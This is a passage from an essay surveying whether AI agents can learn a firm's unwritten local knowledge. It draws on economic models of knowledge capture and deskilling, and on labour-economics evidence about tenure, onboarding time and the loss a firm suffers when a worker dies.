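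Another answer is to keep most of the material out of the context window. Anthropic says its model Fable 5 stays focused over millions of tokens in long tasks and improves its work using its own notes. No Claude window holds millions of tokens, so the harness must be carrying information forward in summaries or notes, much as *Prosaic Continual Learning* proposes. A commenter on *Prosaic Continual Learning* described a related method, recursive language models. The harness stores a long text outside the window, and the model writes code to search it and calls copies of itself to read the pieces. This worked better than giving the model the whole text, even when the text would have fit. With GPT-5, the typical cost was about the same, but the method took several times as long.

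### Fine-tuning for one trade or one firm

Another commenter on the same post suggests specialising models in stages. A legal AI company could fine-tune a general model for law, then for the law of each country, then for one large firm, and then for a department or role. Notes and long contexts would supply the rest. The commenter thinks companies do little of this now because general models improve so quickly that the effort is hardly worthwhile, and expects more of it if progress stalls.

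With low-rank adaptation, each layer is an add-on that takes up about as much memory as a short phone video, according to Transformer. The method suits small adjustments but cannot teach a model a very different skill. Every law firm in a country can share the cost of the national layer, but the last layers contain the local knowledge, and Patel's objection about the laboratory slides applies fully to them.

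*Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that fine-tuning probably won't work for a single firm. A month of recorded work is very little training data. It might bring out what a model already knows, but it can't reliably teach the model something new. The firm would also have to repeat the training for each new model. One commenter reported that forgetting causes no trouble if the firm teaches only the skills for one workflow, but called the evidence anecdotal. Some suppliers don't allow fine-tuning at all, and TrustList lists it as unavailable for GPT-6.2 Astra.

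### Algorithms that learn from as few examples as people do

The most ambitious claim is that AI will develop an algorithm that learns a job from as few examples as a person needs, or fewer. Forethought, a research organisation, makes this claim in *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), which accepts Patel's point that today's algorithms need far more data than people do. Forethought expects AI to match people at AI research first and then to improve its own software very rapidly, producing such an algorithm in the process. Greenblatt likewise expects AI to automate AI research before it can match the best human learners.

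Forethought argues that a learning algorithm developed in a data centre could work in an accounts office, because learning algorithms transfer well even when trained models do not. A network trained on chess plays Go badly, but the algorithm behind AlphaZero mastered both games when trained on each. Similarly, the human brain evolved on the savanna but can handle string theory. These examples make it plausible that a good algorithm would carry over, but they are not evidence that one will be found soon. Forethought is unsure whether ordinary training will ever become as efficient as human learning. It is more hopeful about learning in context, though it thinks models will need to store something like thoughts instead of words, which might help with knowledge that nobody can write down.

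Forethought estimates that 1,000 people in the same job could produce about 300 years of recorded experience in four months by recording their screens and wearing cameras. This works for skills those people share. For skills specific to one role, Forethought says, the AI would have to shadow the one person who does the job, which would be slower. Even an algorithm that learned as efficiently as a person would have to wait for things to happen. If an office closes its books four times a year, any learner that relies on watching sees four examples a year.

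The firm must also agree to let AI learn from its data. Many companies think their data sets them apart from competitors, and AI suppliers win customers by promising never to train on it. Forethought suggests that a supplier could fine-tune a model for one company's use only, and expects competition to push reluctant firms into such deals. It guesses that in competitive industries AI would learn most work within a year of the rapid improvement in AI software. It also acknowledges that employees may strongly resist being replaced. Even after signing such a deal, a firm would still need its employees to let the AI watch them work.

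## The view that the knowledge sits with experienced workers and must come from them

Even an AI that learned as efficiently as a person would need someone to teach it a firm's unwritten practices, usually the longest-serving staff. Two recent economic models therefore treat the supply of knowledge as a separate limit. Experienced workers have to pass on what they know before they leave, and others have to be learning to replace them.

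### How AI comes to cover a firm's own work

*The Capability Transfer* (Catrinescu, 2026) models a firm with junior and senior staff that starts using AI in late 2022. Much of the firm's work resembles work at other firms. The AI supplier learns this part from all its customers, so AI takes it on regardless of what the firm does. The rest depends on details specific to the firm, such as its clients, its old software, its regulator's habits and the reasons for past decisions. AI learns this part only when the firm's own seniors do the work with its help. Once AI "covers" a task, anyone using it gets a decent result, so a junior can do the task.

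The covered share of the firm-specific work changes over time according to

dc/dt = λ × n × u × S × (1 − c) − μ × c

Here c is the covered share, n is the number of seniors relative to the firm's total workload, u is the fraction of their work that seniors hand to the AI, and S is their skill, which Catrinescu fixes at 1. The capture rate, λ, measures how quickly the firm turns its seniors' use of the AI into work the AI can do without them. The renewal rate, μ, is the fraction of covered work that goes out of date each year as products, rules and technology change.

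In the hypothetical clerk's office, the first term grows when the clerk corrects the agent's handling of a courier invoice and the firm keeps the correction. The second term applies when the deputy retires and the note that he approves large invoices becomes wrong. The factor (1 − c) is there because seniors can teach the AI only what it does not already cover.

Catrinescu thinks the capture rate depends more on a firm's habits than on the technology. It is high if the firm reuses its senior workers' corrections, logs which outputs they approve or reject, and records what they change before signing off on an agent's work. The main case sets the rate at zero because every deployment Catrinescu had seen discarded the corrections by default.

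### Where the covered share settles

The share stops changing when the gain equals the loss, which happens at

c = G ÷ (G + μ), where G = λ × n × u × S

Catrinescu sets μ, the share of covered work the AI loses each year, at 0.03, and in the model seniors hand about 28% of their work to the AI. If the capture rate is 1, the firm eventually needs only about 0.225 seniors per unit of work, down from 0.50 in 2022. G, the share of uncovered work the AI learns each year, is then 0.225 × 0.28 = 0.063. The AI's coverage levels off at G/(G + μ) = 0.063/0.093, or about 68% of the firm-specific work (Catrinescu's more exact figure is 67.5%). At that level, yearly gains and losses each equal about two percentage points of all the firm-specific work.

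If the capture rate is zero, nothing offsets the loss, so the covered share falls from 50% to 30% by 2040 and keeps falling towards zero.

The capture rate is a speed, so a rate of 1 does not mean that the firm captures everything. Catrinescu also tries a rate of 2. The long-run shares below for rates other than 0 and 1 come from putting those rates into the same formula. The dates come from Catrinescu's simulations.

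| Capture rate | Long-run share of firm-specific work that AI covers | Year by which the number of seniors has halved |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 2051 |
| 0.25 | 42% | 2048 |
| 0.5 | 55% | 2044 |
| 1 | 67.5% | 2037 |
| 2 | 78% | 2034 |

As a firm's AI covers more work, the firm keeps fewer senior workers to teach it, which slows further capture of their knowledge. With the same inputs, a firm that kept all of its 2022 seniors would reach about 82% instead of 67.5%.

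The renewal rate matters nearly as much as the capture rate, and nobody has measured either. Catrinescu assumes a renewal rate of 3% a year. The labour-market data firm Lightcast found that 37% of the skills requested in the average American job changed between 2016 and 2021, or about 9% a year, which Catrinescu treats as an upper limit. At that pace the long-run share would be about 55%. Catrinescu also assumes that 40% of the work is firm-specific, but any figure from 20% to 60% gives a long-run share between 66% and 69%.

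The equation's most important assumption is that only seniors using the AI can raise the covered share. Because the model assumes this, it cannot show that the knowledge has to come from them. It leaves out Amodei's proposal, in which an agent reads the firm's history and asks questions. If an agent could learn 3% of the uncovered work a year from the firm's files alone, the long-run covered share without any capture would be one half, not zero. Zero is also implausible for written facts, since a junior can update a price list. The model fits a clerk's feel for a suspicious invoice much better than it fits knowledge of who approves large invoices.

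### Where the next experts come from

In Catrinescu's model, seniors retire, and a junior becomes a senior only by practising without help on work that AI does not cover. In the main case, by 2035 juniors hand 57% of their work to AI and the firm trains new seniors at 36% of its 2022 rate. In 2032, the number of seniors falls below what the firm needs. The firm loses 1.5% of its output by 2035 and 9% by 2050. Almost none of this loss is in firm-specific work, because the remaining seniors do that work first.

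A firm can avoid most of the shortage by giving a fifth of the uncovered work to juniors to do unaided. It then loses about 4% of its output each year, because juniors do the work less well. Catrinescu expects managers to refuse, since managers in the model look only about three years ahead and the loss is immediate.

The assumption that using AI weakens skill has some support. Catrinescu cites a study of four Polish endoscopy centres by Budzyń and colleagues, in which experienced doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of unassisted colonoscopies before the centres began using AI detection and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational and covered only three months before and after the change. In a randomized trial by Bastani and colleagues, school students with unrestricted AI help did 17% worse in a later exam without it, but students whose AI withheld solutions did no worse, so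 the loss depends partly on how people use the tool. Both studies measured general skills, not knowledge of a particular workplace.

Ide applies the same concern to the whole economy. In his model, people spend one period as novices and the next as experts. Experts can use either novices or machines for routine tasks. Each task a novice does brings her into contact with an expert, whose skill she can absorb. When she becomes an expert, she is as good as the best expert she met, unless an idea of her own is better. If machines do more of the routine work, today's experts save money, but novices meet fewer experts and the next generation knows less.

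The stock of tacit knowledge, k, grows from one generation to the next according to

kₜ₊₁ = (L + ν)^θ × kₜ

L is the amount of routine work that novices do, ν is society's capacity for new ideas, and θ measures how widely experts differ in skill. Meeting more experts is more valuable when their skills differ widely, because the best of them will be much better than the rest.

In the model, firms automate more entry-level work than is good for society. Novices would pay to learn, but they have no savings and their wages cannot fall below zero. They also cannot tell in advance which experts are worth learning from. Experts therefore do not collect the full value of what they teach, so automation costs them less than it costs society.

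To estimate the damage, Ide calculates how much automating a fraction a of entry-level tasks would reduce annual growth, in percentage points:

Δg = 100 × (1 + g) × [1 − (1 − a × x^(1/θ))^(θ/T)]

He sets growth before the change, g, at 2% a year, the American average over 150 years, and the length of each career stage, T, at 20 years. For θ he uses 0.5, the value chosen in an earlier study to match the spread of American earnings. He sets x, the share of growth that comes from people learning from one another, at 65%. To get this figure, he doubles the midpoint of two estimates of how much growth comes from ideas spreading between countries, 40% and 25%. The doubling assumes that ideas spreading within a country contribute as much.

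For a, he uses 5% and 30%, based on other economists' forecasts of AI adoption. The lower figure is the share of tasks that AI can affect (19.9%) multiplied by the share of those currently profitable to automate (23%). For the higher figure, he assumes that AI can affect 60% of tasks and that automating half of them will be profitable.

In the 30% case, x^(1/θ) is 0.65² = 0.4225, so automation removes 0.3 × 0.4225 = 12.7% of what feeds the growth of knowledge. Raising the remaining 0.873 to the power 0.5/20 gives 0.9966, and the loss is about 0.35 percentage points a year. In the 5% case, the loss is 0.05 points a year.

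These losses would eventually outweigh the gains. In the 30% case, AI raises output by 7% at first, but the gain disappears by 2055 and output is 14% lower in 2100 than it would have been without AI. If entry-level jobs came back after 20 years, growth would recover, but the initial gain would still be lost.

Ide calls the exercise "neither a formal calibration nor a forecast". Other values he considers reasonable give losses from 0.006 to 0.54 points. He leaves out any help AI might give to innovation and assumes that every entry-level task teaches novices equally well. If the tasks AI takes over teach novices little, the loss would be much smaller.

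His estimate also concerns expertise that people take from one employer to another. A firm that stops training juniors in its own ways bears the loss itself, so it has a stronger reason to keep training them. It might still stop if its managers are as short-sighted as Catrinescu's.

### Why a worker might hold back

Neither model includes workers who refuse to teach. In Catrinescu's model, senior workers use the AI as much as their manager wants, although the table shows that the more the firm captures, the sooner it cuts their number in half.

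The clerk might refuse because she could lose part of her wage. She earns $45,000, which is $5,000 more than other firms would offer. Once she has written everything down and a newcomer or an agent can match her, the firm no longer has a reason to pay the extra $5,000. If she had expected to stay another ten years, writing the notes would cost her $50,000.

She could lose much more if the firm dismissed her. Catrinescu assumes that a senior on €85,000 finds another job at €55,000 and compares the two salaries over 15 years. At an interest rate of 3%, the difference is worth about €358,000 today. Much of that loss may come from AI lowering the value of her general expertise, which she could not prevent by keeping quiet.

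The firm could offer to buy what she knows. If an agent with her notes could do her job for $15,000 a year, the firm would save $30,000 a year and could compensate her for losing $5,000. But the two sides may find it hard to agree. The firm can't judge what her knowledge is worth until she has shared it, and then it no longer needs to pay. The firm also can't be sure she has shared everything. She could describe the courier invoices in detail and leave out that the payment run has to stay on Thursday. A promise to keep her on would help only if she believed it.

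A worker who withholds what she knows is in a weaker position if a colleague knows the same things, because the firm can ask the colleague instead. Withholding works best for knowledge that only one person has, which is also the knowledge a firm most needs to record. Surveys and interviews are needed to find out whether many workers withhold what they know.

The prospect of recording can also discourage workers from learning. A new clerk who thinks the firm will soon copy what she learns into an agent expects no later return from learning it. She will want full pay from the start, so the firm will have to bear the whole cost of training her. Ide finds a similar effect with AI systems that advise experts, because novices who expect to rely on such a system later have less reason to learn now.

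### Whether the firm needs her consent

The opposite argument is that AI will let firms record local knowledge whether or not workers choose to share it. In *Transformative AI and Firms*, Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs describe firm-specific expertise as capital that belongs to the employer but cannot be fully separated from the employees who hold it. They expect very capable AI to turn some of this expertise into machine capital that firms can buy and sell. Chatterji was OpenAI's chief economist when the paper appeared, though he did not write it for the company.

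They reason that an expert's tacit knowledge is hard to pass on, while a machine's is stored in its weights and can be copied without anyone having to explain it. The clerk has to stop suspicious invoices to do her job, and the firm owns the record of the ones she stops. If a model can learn from that record, she teaches it by doing her job.

This changes who has bargaining power. According to the property-rights theory of the firm, which Oliver Hart and others developed, ownership matters because contracts cannot cover everything, and the owner decides what happens in the cases they leave out. The firm cannot own what is in the clerk's head, which she can take with her, but it can own a file or a set of weights and keep using it after she has gone. Recording could also move decisions up to head office, because agents that record local facts as they work can give it more of the knowledge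 that Hayek thought could not reach a central authority.

Chatterji and colleagues retell an older case in which a company obtained a craftsman's tacit knowledge. In 1985, engineers at Matsushita were trying to build a home bread-making machine, but the dough kept baking unevenly. They compared X-rays of machine-kneaded and hand-kneaded loaves and learned nothing useful. A software developer, Ikuko Tanaka, then spent months learning from the head baker at a hotel in Osaka and noticed how he stretched and twisted the dough. After another year of work, the machine could make the same movement.

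The story supports both sides. Matsushita got the knowledge and could put it into every machine it sold, but studying the finished loaves had failed, and it succeeded only after the baker let somebody work beside him. The baker had little to lose, because a home bread-maker was no threat to a hotel kitchen, whereas the clerk would be teaching her own replacement. A model might learn as little from her file of stopped invoices as the engineers learned from the X-rays.

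She can also make the record less useful without openly refusing to help, for example by using the agent as little as possible or correcting its mistakes without giving a reason. In Catrinescu's model, if seniors handed the AI half as much work, the long-run covered share would fall from 67.5% to about 57%, which would slow the firm down but not stop it.

The firm's record also contains only what its staff knew when they made it. Catrinescu simulates a shock in 2040, such as a new regulatory regime, that cuts the share of firm-specific work AI covers by 25 percentage points. In the firm with a capture rate of 1, that share is 69% before the shock and 59% twelve years later. In the firm that never captured anything, it falls from 30% to 5% and stays there. Both firms need experienced people to work out the new rules before an AI can learn them. A worker whose old knowledge is already recorded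 can therefore still bargain over what she learns next, and her position is strongest in firms whose practices change quickly.

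## How long people take to learn a firm's ways, and how much of that is specific to the firm

People who argue about whether agents can acquire local knowledge mostly guess at how much of it there is. Patel's figure of six months for a new employee was common opinion, and Catrinescu assumed that 40% of a firm's work is specific to it. Labour economists have studied the question in human workers since the 1980s. Most have tried to infer the answer from wages, because wage data are plentiful. A few have asked managers how long new staff take to become fully productive, or have estimated what new staff add to a firm's output.

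### Inferring the answer from wages

If employers share the gains from firm-specific training with their workers, as Becker expected, a worker's pay should rise with her tenure as well as with her total years of work. Theodoropoulos and Singleton (2026), in *Returns to Tenure*, write the equation that economists usually fit to the data as

ln wᵢₜ = α + f(Tenureᵢₜ) + g(Experienceᵢₜ) + uᵢₜ

Here w is the wage of worker i in year t, f is the effect of time with the present employer, g is the effect of total work experience, α is a constant, and u is everything else that affects pay. Because the wage is in logarithms, the effects are roughly percentages. If f is 0.10 at ten years, someone with ten years at one firm earns about 10% more than someone with the same total experience who has just changed jobs.

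One difficulty is that u includes how well the worker suits the job, which economists call match quality. Suppose a company hires 100 clerks who never learn anything about it. Fifty suit the job and earn $50,000, and fifty suit it badly and earn $40,000, so average pay is $45,000. Each year 10% of the well-matched clerks and 40% of the badly matched ones leave. After five years about 30 well-matched clerks and 4 badly matched ones remain, and they earn $48,800 on average. A researcher who compared them with new hires would conclude that five years' tenure raises pay by 8.5%, although nobody has had a raise. Able and motivated people also tend to earn more and stay longer, which also biases the estimate upward.

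Tenure and experience both go up by one year for every year a person stays in a job, so separating their effects requires comparisons with people who change jobs.

Two early papers dealt with these difficulties in different ways. Altonji and Shakotko (1987) compared a worker's tenure in each year with her average tenure over the whole job. A clerk observed from her first year to her ninth would have an average tenure of five years, so she would be four years below it at the start and four years above it at the end. These deviations add up to zero for every worker, whether the match is good or bad, so they cannot be correlated with match quality as long as it stays constant. Applied to the 100 clerks, the method would correctly show no return to tenure. Altonji and Shakotko found that real wages rose by less than 1% for each year of tenure.

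Topel (1991) measured how fast pay rises within a job, which combines the effects of tenure and experience. To estimate the effect of experience alone, he compared the starting pay of new hires who had different amounts of experience, then subtracted this effect from the total. If clerks' pay rises by 5% a year within a job, and each extra year of earlier experience adds 3% to a new clerk's starting pay, the return to tenure is 2% a year. This method probably subtracts too much, because experienced people have had longer to find a job that suits them, so part of their higher starting pay reflects a better match. Topel therefore regarded his estimate that ten years' tenure raised wages by nearly 30% as a lower bound. Both papers used the same long-running survey of American households.

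Later work did not settle the disagreement. Altonji and Williams (1998) pointed out that match quality can change during a job, and that these changes are part of why people quit or lose their jobs. They argued that without strong, untestable assumptions, the data give only upper and lower limits for the return to tenure.

### Forty-seven studies and no agreed figure

Theodoropoulos and Singleton compared 47 published studies from 13 countries. The estimated effect of ten years' tenure on pay runs from about zero to nearly 30%. Many of the estimates lie between zero and 5%, and a few are negative. The spread is hard to interpret because the studies differ in many ways. Some used hourly pay and others annual earnings including bonuses, and some covered only men or only one large firm.

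Theodoropoulos and Singleton applied the common methods of estimating how pay rises with time at a firm to one set of British payroll records, to see how much the method alone matters. The records covered about 154,000 jobs held by full-time private-sector employees between 2005 and 2020. A plain regression, with no correction for match quality, gave the steepest rise in pay. Altonji and Shakotko's method gave a gain of about 5.4% after five years, 6.5% after ten and 4.4% after twenty. When Theodoropoulos and Singleton instead allowed each pairing of worker and firm its own fixed level of pay, they found no return distinguishable from zero until about the twentieth year, when it became slightly negative.

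Estimates of the return to tenure can be too low because firms raise pay and hire in the same good years, so high pay coincides with many newcomers. Snell and colleagues (2018) corrected for this in German and Portuguese data, and the estimated returns rose by 20–40%. An increase of that size would raise a 5% return to only 6–7%.

Even a perfect estimate of how much pay rises with tenure would not measure firm-specific human capital, as Theodoropoulos and Singleton point out. Pay can rise with tenure when nobody learns anything, for example because a firm holds back some pay in the early years to encourage people to stay. Workers may also be learning things they can use elsewhere. Neal (1995) found that people who lost their jobs kept much of the pay advantage linked to their tenure if they found work in the same industry, but lost much more of it if they changed industry. Part of what looked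 like knowledge of a firm was therefore knowledge of an industry, which an AI agent could learn from other firms.

A low return to tenure does not show that there is little to learn either. Adda and Dustmann (2023) stress that wages do not fully reflect productivity when few other employers are competing for a worker. Becker's theory implies the same, because the invented clerk's pay reflects only half of what her knowledge is worth to her employer. The wage studies show fairly well that most workers do not earn much more for knowing their employer, but they do not show how much that knowledge is worth to the employer.

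### Asking the managers

A more direct method is to ask the people who supervise new staff. Caplin, Lee and colleagues did this in Denmark for *How Worker Productivity and Wages Grow with Tenure and Experience* (2022). In November 2020 a survey agency invited managers or owners of 15,000 private firms with at least five employees to complete a questionnaire, and 2,747 did. Each manager named the most common occupation at the firm and imagined hiring someone for it who was at least 35 and had no relevant experience. The manager then judged whether that person would be close to maximum productivity after one year or would still have substantially more to gain from staying. Managers who thought it would take longer than a year estimated how many years.

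About half of the firms (48.5%) said that one year was enough for a novice. Another 14% said two years, 27% said three or four, and 10% said five or more, so nearly 40% thought a novice needed at least three years. The average was 2.2 years overall, 2.9 in occupations requiring a high level of knowledge, 2.3 in management and in skilled manual work, 1.8 in office work and customer service, and 1.5 in unskilled manual work. Similarly, Theodoropoulos and Singleton describe a Norwegian study by Ding (2022), which found that most of the wage gain from tenure comes in the first years of a job.

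Occupation explained only about 6% of the differences between firms, and two firms that employ the same sort of worker often gave quite different answers. Some of this variation must be noise, because managers were estimating from memory, but we would also expect it if part of the difficulty were specific to each firm.

The answers also depend on the standard people have in mind. In an older American survey, more than 80% of workers said a newcomer could be fully trained and qualified for their job within a year, but being qualified is a lower standard than being as productive as one will ever be. Even the Danish standard may miss some local knowledge. For example, a manager might well call the clerk fully productive after a year even if nobody had tried to move the payment run from Thursday in that time.

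Many workers leave before they have finished learning. In Denmark, 32% of office and customer service staff aged 35 to 54 leave during their first year, and 23% of those who remain leave during the second, according to the appendix on separation rates by Caplin and colleagues. Nearly half are gone within two years, about the time a novice in such a job takes to become fully productive.

Caplin and colleagues checked some of the managers' answers against official registers. The managers' figures for novice pay, as a share of what fully productive staff earn, were very close to those in the registers. The researchers could not check the learning times this way, because the registers do not record what each worker produces. Small firms also dominate the results, with only 97 responses from firms with 200 or more employees, where a newcomer may have many more people, systems and unwritten exceptions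 to learn.

### Hires who already know the trade

The managers also said how long people with relevant experience at other firms would need. These hires most resemble an AI agent that knows the trade but not the firm. The table groups firms by how long the managers thought a complete novice would take.

| Time a novice needs | Hire with no relevant experience | 1–2 years elsewhere | 3–4 years elsewhere | 5–9 years elsewhere | 10 years or more elsewhere |
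|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 years | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| 3–4 years | 3.2 | 2.1 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 5 years or more | 5.9 | 4.1 | 2.7 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| All jobs | 2.2 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

The entries are average years at the new firm before the hire reaches maximum productivity. Someone with ten or more years in the trade needs 0.7 years, or about eight months. That is about a third of what a novice needs, and close to the figure that Patel took from common opinion. In jobs that a novice learns in a year, an experienced hire needs half as long. In the hardest jobs, an experienced hire needs about a fifth as long as a novice, but that is still more than a year.

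In the hardest jobs, the first three or four years of experience elsewhere in the trade shorten the time a newcomer needs to learn the job at the firm by about 3.2 years. Further experience saves less time, and in most jobs the added experience between the last two columns of the table saves almost none. Newcomers evidently have to learn some things at the firm itself, however long they have worked elsewhere.

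The questionnaire makes these figures rougher than they look. According to the wording that Caplin and colleagues published, managers had to answer in whole years. For a job that a novice learns in one year, they could enter only 0 or 1 for an experienced hire, so the average of 0.5 means that about half entered 0 and the rest entered 1. A manager who believed the answer was six weeks could not say so. The form also did not allow answers in which more experience lengthened the time needed, so managers could not report hires who have to unlearn a former employer's habits, who may be rare but certainly exist.

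### Productivity rises faster than pay

To turn learning times into productivity, Caplin and colleagues combined them with the wages that managers said they would offer. They assumed that productivity grows at a steady rate R until the worker has spent the necessary time T* at the firm, and then stops growing:

log P = −R × max(T* − T, 0)

P is productivity as a share of the maximum and T is tenure so far. They also assumed that a worker's pay and productivity, each as a share of its own maximum, balance out over the expected length of a job, and then chose the R that best fitted the wages. For jobs that take a novice five years or more, R is 7.6% a year and T* averages 5.9 years, so a novice starts at about 64% of full productivity.

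To find how much of the growth is specific to the firm, they compared two people with the same total experience. One has spent n years at this firm, and the other has spent n years at other firms and has just arrived. The yearly return to tenure is

R_T = [P(0, n) − P(n, 0)] ÷ n

where the first number in each bracket is years of relevant experience elsewhere, the second is years at this firm, and n is the time that a novice needs to reach full productivity. The same calculation with wages gives the wage return to tenure.

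| Time a novice needs | Productivity gain per year of tenure | Wage gain per year of tenure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 10.8% | 4.8% |
| 2 years | 7.8% | 2.7% |
| 3–4 years | 4.8% | 1.6% |
| 5 years or more | 3.0% | 1.1% |

Productivity rises with tenure two to three times as fast as wages do, averaging 7.9% a year over all jobs, compared with 3.2% for wages. If a firm replaces someone who has spent five years in one of the hardest jobs with someone who has done the same work elsewhere for five years, the newcomer would start 15% behind according to the productivity figures, but only 5.5% behind according to the wage figures.

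The gap between pay and productivity is about the size that Becker's reasoning predicts. In the clerk's case, with training costs shared equally, her output net of those costs rises by $30,000 after the first year, twice the rise in her pay. If a firm overpays people while they learn and underpays them later, wage data will understate how much there is to learn there.

The productivity figures depend on more assumptions than the learning times do. Many managers said they would pay an experienced recruit the full wage from the start, although the recruit would need months to become fully productive. To explain this, Caplin and colleagues assumed that starting pay exceeds starting productivity by 7%, the smallest excess that fitted the answers. A larger excess would also fit and would make the productivity returns larger.

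With the 7% figure, people with ten or more years in the trade start about 6% below full productivity in the easiest jobs and 8% below in the hardest. For novices the shortfalls are 11% and 36%. The estimate for experienced hires mostly reproduces the 7% input, so it is closer to a minimum than a measurement. But it suggests how a hire can need eight months to learn a firm's ways and still do most of the job from the first week.

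### Learning from the people nearby

*The Power of Proximity to Coworkers* (Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais, 2026) provides some evidence on how newcomers learn, which the learning times do not show. It studied software engineers at a Fortune 500 firm from 2019 to 2024. When the firm closed its offices in 2020, teams that had sat together lost that contact, while teams whose members already worked in different places lost much less. The researchers compared how the two kinds of team changed to separate the effect of distance from everything else that happened that year. They ran the same comparison in reverse using the firm's orders to return to the office in 2022 and 2023.

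Engineers who sat near their teammates received 18.3% more feedback on their code and wrote better code. The gains went mainly to younger engineers and recent hires. Experienced engineers wrote less code when they sat near colleagues, which suggests that helping newcomers takes up their time. In *How do Workers Learn?*, Ma, Nakab and Vidart (2026) found in German and American data that people learn less from coworkers as they gain experience, while formal training first becomes more important and later less so. In their model, remote work slows wage growth early in a career, and extra formal training makes up only part of the loss.

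Feedback on code can teach an engineer how her firm's software fits together and how to write better code anywhere. Some economists think the second kind of learning accounts for much of the return to tenure measured in wage studies. Theodoropoulos and Singleton cite a model by Jarosch and colleagues (2021) in which people learn from colleagues who know more than they do and take the knowledge with them when they leave. On that account, tenure matters partly because it gives people time to learn from their colleagues.

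The engineers' result also bears on the cost of onboarding. If a newcomer reaches full productivity in eight months because two senior colleagues answered her questions, their lost output is part of that cost. The Danish managers reported only on the newcomer's productivity.

### New hires in Belgium

One study found no cost at all on the newcomer's side. Vandenberghe (2025), in *Productivity Labour Adjustment Costs*, used the accounts of 7,069 Belgian firms from 2014 to 2022, which record how many people joined and left each year. He estimated whether firms with a larger share of new hires produced less per worker than otherwise similar firms. The productivity of a new hire relative to someone who stayed is

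λ = 1 + η ÷ (1 + a)

where η is the effect of the share of new hires on the logarithm of output per worker, and a is the effect of the firm's size. If λ is below 1, new hires produce less than the staff who stayed. In Vandenberghe's preferred estimate η is 0.075 and a is −0.450, so λ is 1 + 0.075 ÷ 0.550, or about 1.14. New hires appear to be 14% more productive than everyone else.

His other two methods gave 0.97, a shortfall of 3%. One was a plain regression, and its shortfall is well within the margin of error. The other, like his preferred method, uses the firm's purchases of materials and services to allow for good and bad years. Vandenberghe calls the finding for new hires less robust than the rest because he could not separate a temporary handicap from lasting differences between new hires and existing employees.

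The 14% figure is hard to believe as a measure of what newcomers can do. Firms hire when business is going well, so a large share of new hires may reflect a good year, and the correction for this may be incomplete. The same estimates imply that people in their last year before early retirement reduce their firm's output, with a productivity of −0.34. Vandenberghe reads this as a collapse of effort before retirement, but firms in difficulty may also offer early retirement, in which case the estimate would partly reflect the firm's difficulty rather than the retirees' work.

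Vandenberghe's method also assumes that new hires have no effect on the people around them. If senior staff produce less because they are teaching, as the engineers' result suggests, he is measuring newcomers against a lowered standard. He also counts as staying many people in their second or third year who are still learning. Both problems make new hires look more productive than they are.

The 3% shortfall is much easier to reconcile with the Danish answers. If most Belgian recruits already knew their trade, and their starting shortfalls of 6–8% disappeared over a year or so, their average shortfall during the first year would be only a few per cent. A study of firms' total output would have trouble detecting that, and Vandenberghe's data could not show how much relevant experience each recruit had. Novices in the hardest jobs should have clearly detectable shortfalls, but there are fewer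 of them.

Other Belgian evidence suggests that tenure has a real but modest value. Gagliardi and colleagues (2023), as described by Theodoropoulos and Singleton, also estimated productivity from firms' output. They found that firms with longer-serving staff produce more, that each further year adds less, and that the effect is stronger in routine and less complex work. This agrees with the Danish finding that experience elsewhere is a poor substitute for tenure in the easier jobs. The result is slightly surprising, because one might expect the professions to depend most on local knowledge. Perhaps the general part of routine work is easy to learn, and most of what remains is how the particular firm does it.

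Someone who already knows the trade seems to need months to learn a firm's ways, and a year or more in the hardest jobs. The output lost in the meantime is probably a small part of the job's value on ordinary days, which gives some support to the view that agents can cope without much local knowledge. But average output is a poor guide to the rare days when missing knowledge does serious harm, and a newcomer's shortfall is small partly because colleagues answer her questions and cover for her. A better test of how much local knowledge matters is what happens to a firm when the person who has it leaves.

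There is still no month-by-month record of what experienced people produce after they join a new firm in the same trade. It would also need to include how much time colleagues spend helping them, and whether newcomers find what they need in documents, by asking someone or only through practice. Call centres and software companies already log much of the work itself. Without those other details, it is unclear whether the eight months in the Danish survey consist mostly of reading that an agent might finish in an afternoon or of gaining experience that no one has written down.

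## What a firm loses when an experienced worker leaves

Most departures are a poor guide to what a firm loses, because people tend to leave firms that are already in trouble. Suppose losing a clerk does an accounts office no harm. Out of 100 offices, 80 are healthy and have steady output, and a tenth of them lose a clerk in a given year. The other 20 are losing customers. Their output falls by 20%, and half of them lose a clerk. Output then falls by an average of 11% in the 18 offices that lost a clerk and 2% in the 82 that did not. A researcher who compared the two groups would wrongly attribute a drop of about nine percentage points to the departures. Such comparisons can also understate the loss, since a firm that dismisses someone unsuited to the job may do better afterwards.

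Economists therefore look for departures unrelated to how the firm is doing. Sudden deaths come closest, because a clerk is about as likely to die in a car accident whether her office is thriving or failing.

### Thirty-four thousand deaths in Germany

Simon Jäger, Jörg Heining and Nathan Lazarus (2024) applied this method to German social security records. Their paper is the latest version of the study Jäger outlined on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. German employers must report why each job ended, including when the worker died. The researchers kept deaths of full-time workers under 65 who had no hospital stay or long sick leave in the previous five years. The records do not give the cause of death, so this rule is a rough way to exclude long illnesses while keeping strokes and accidents. It removed 42% of the deaths in the 2022 version by Jäger and Heining.

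The sample consists of firms with 3 to 30 full-time employees. In a large firm, somebody dies fairly often, and one death hardly changes the average. The researchers also left out firms where several people died in the same year, because a disaster could hurt the firm in other ways. They then paired each person who died with a living worker of the same age, sex and education, on similar pay, at a firm of the same size where nobody died that year. The effect of a death is

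(change at the firm where someone died) − (change at the paired firm)

For example, if colleagues' pay rose by €487 at a firm where a worker died and by €300 at a comparison firm, the effect would be €187. The method assumes that the two groups of firms would have changed in the same way without the deaths. They had done so in the years before, and afterwards both groups were equally likely to have another death.

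A year after a worker's death, the firm had on average 0.34 fewer workers than it would have had otherwise. The shortfall was 0.12 after two years and too small to detect after three. The shortfall was less than one worker partly because some of the workers who died would have left anyway. Firms made 0.40 extra hires in the first year, 0.23 in the second and 0.08 in the third. The new hires were older and more experienced than the firm's usual recruits, so they resembled the person they replaced.

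Yearly pay for the remaining full-time staff rose by €187, or 0.66%, in the first year and was still detectably higher in the third. Over five years, the firm paid all the colleagues combined an extra €4,241, about 13% of the dead worker's annual earnings. Colleagues were also slightly more likely to stay at the firm.

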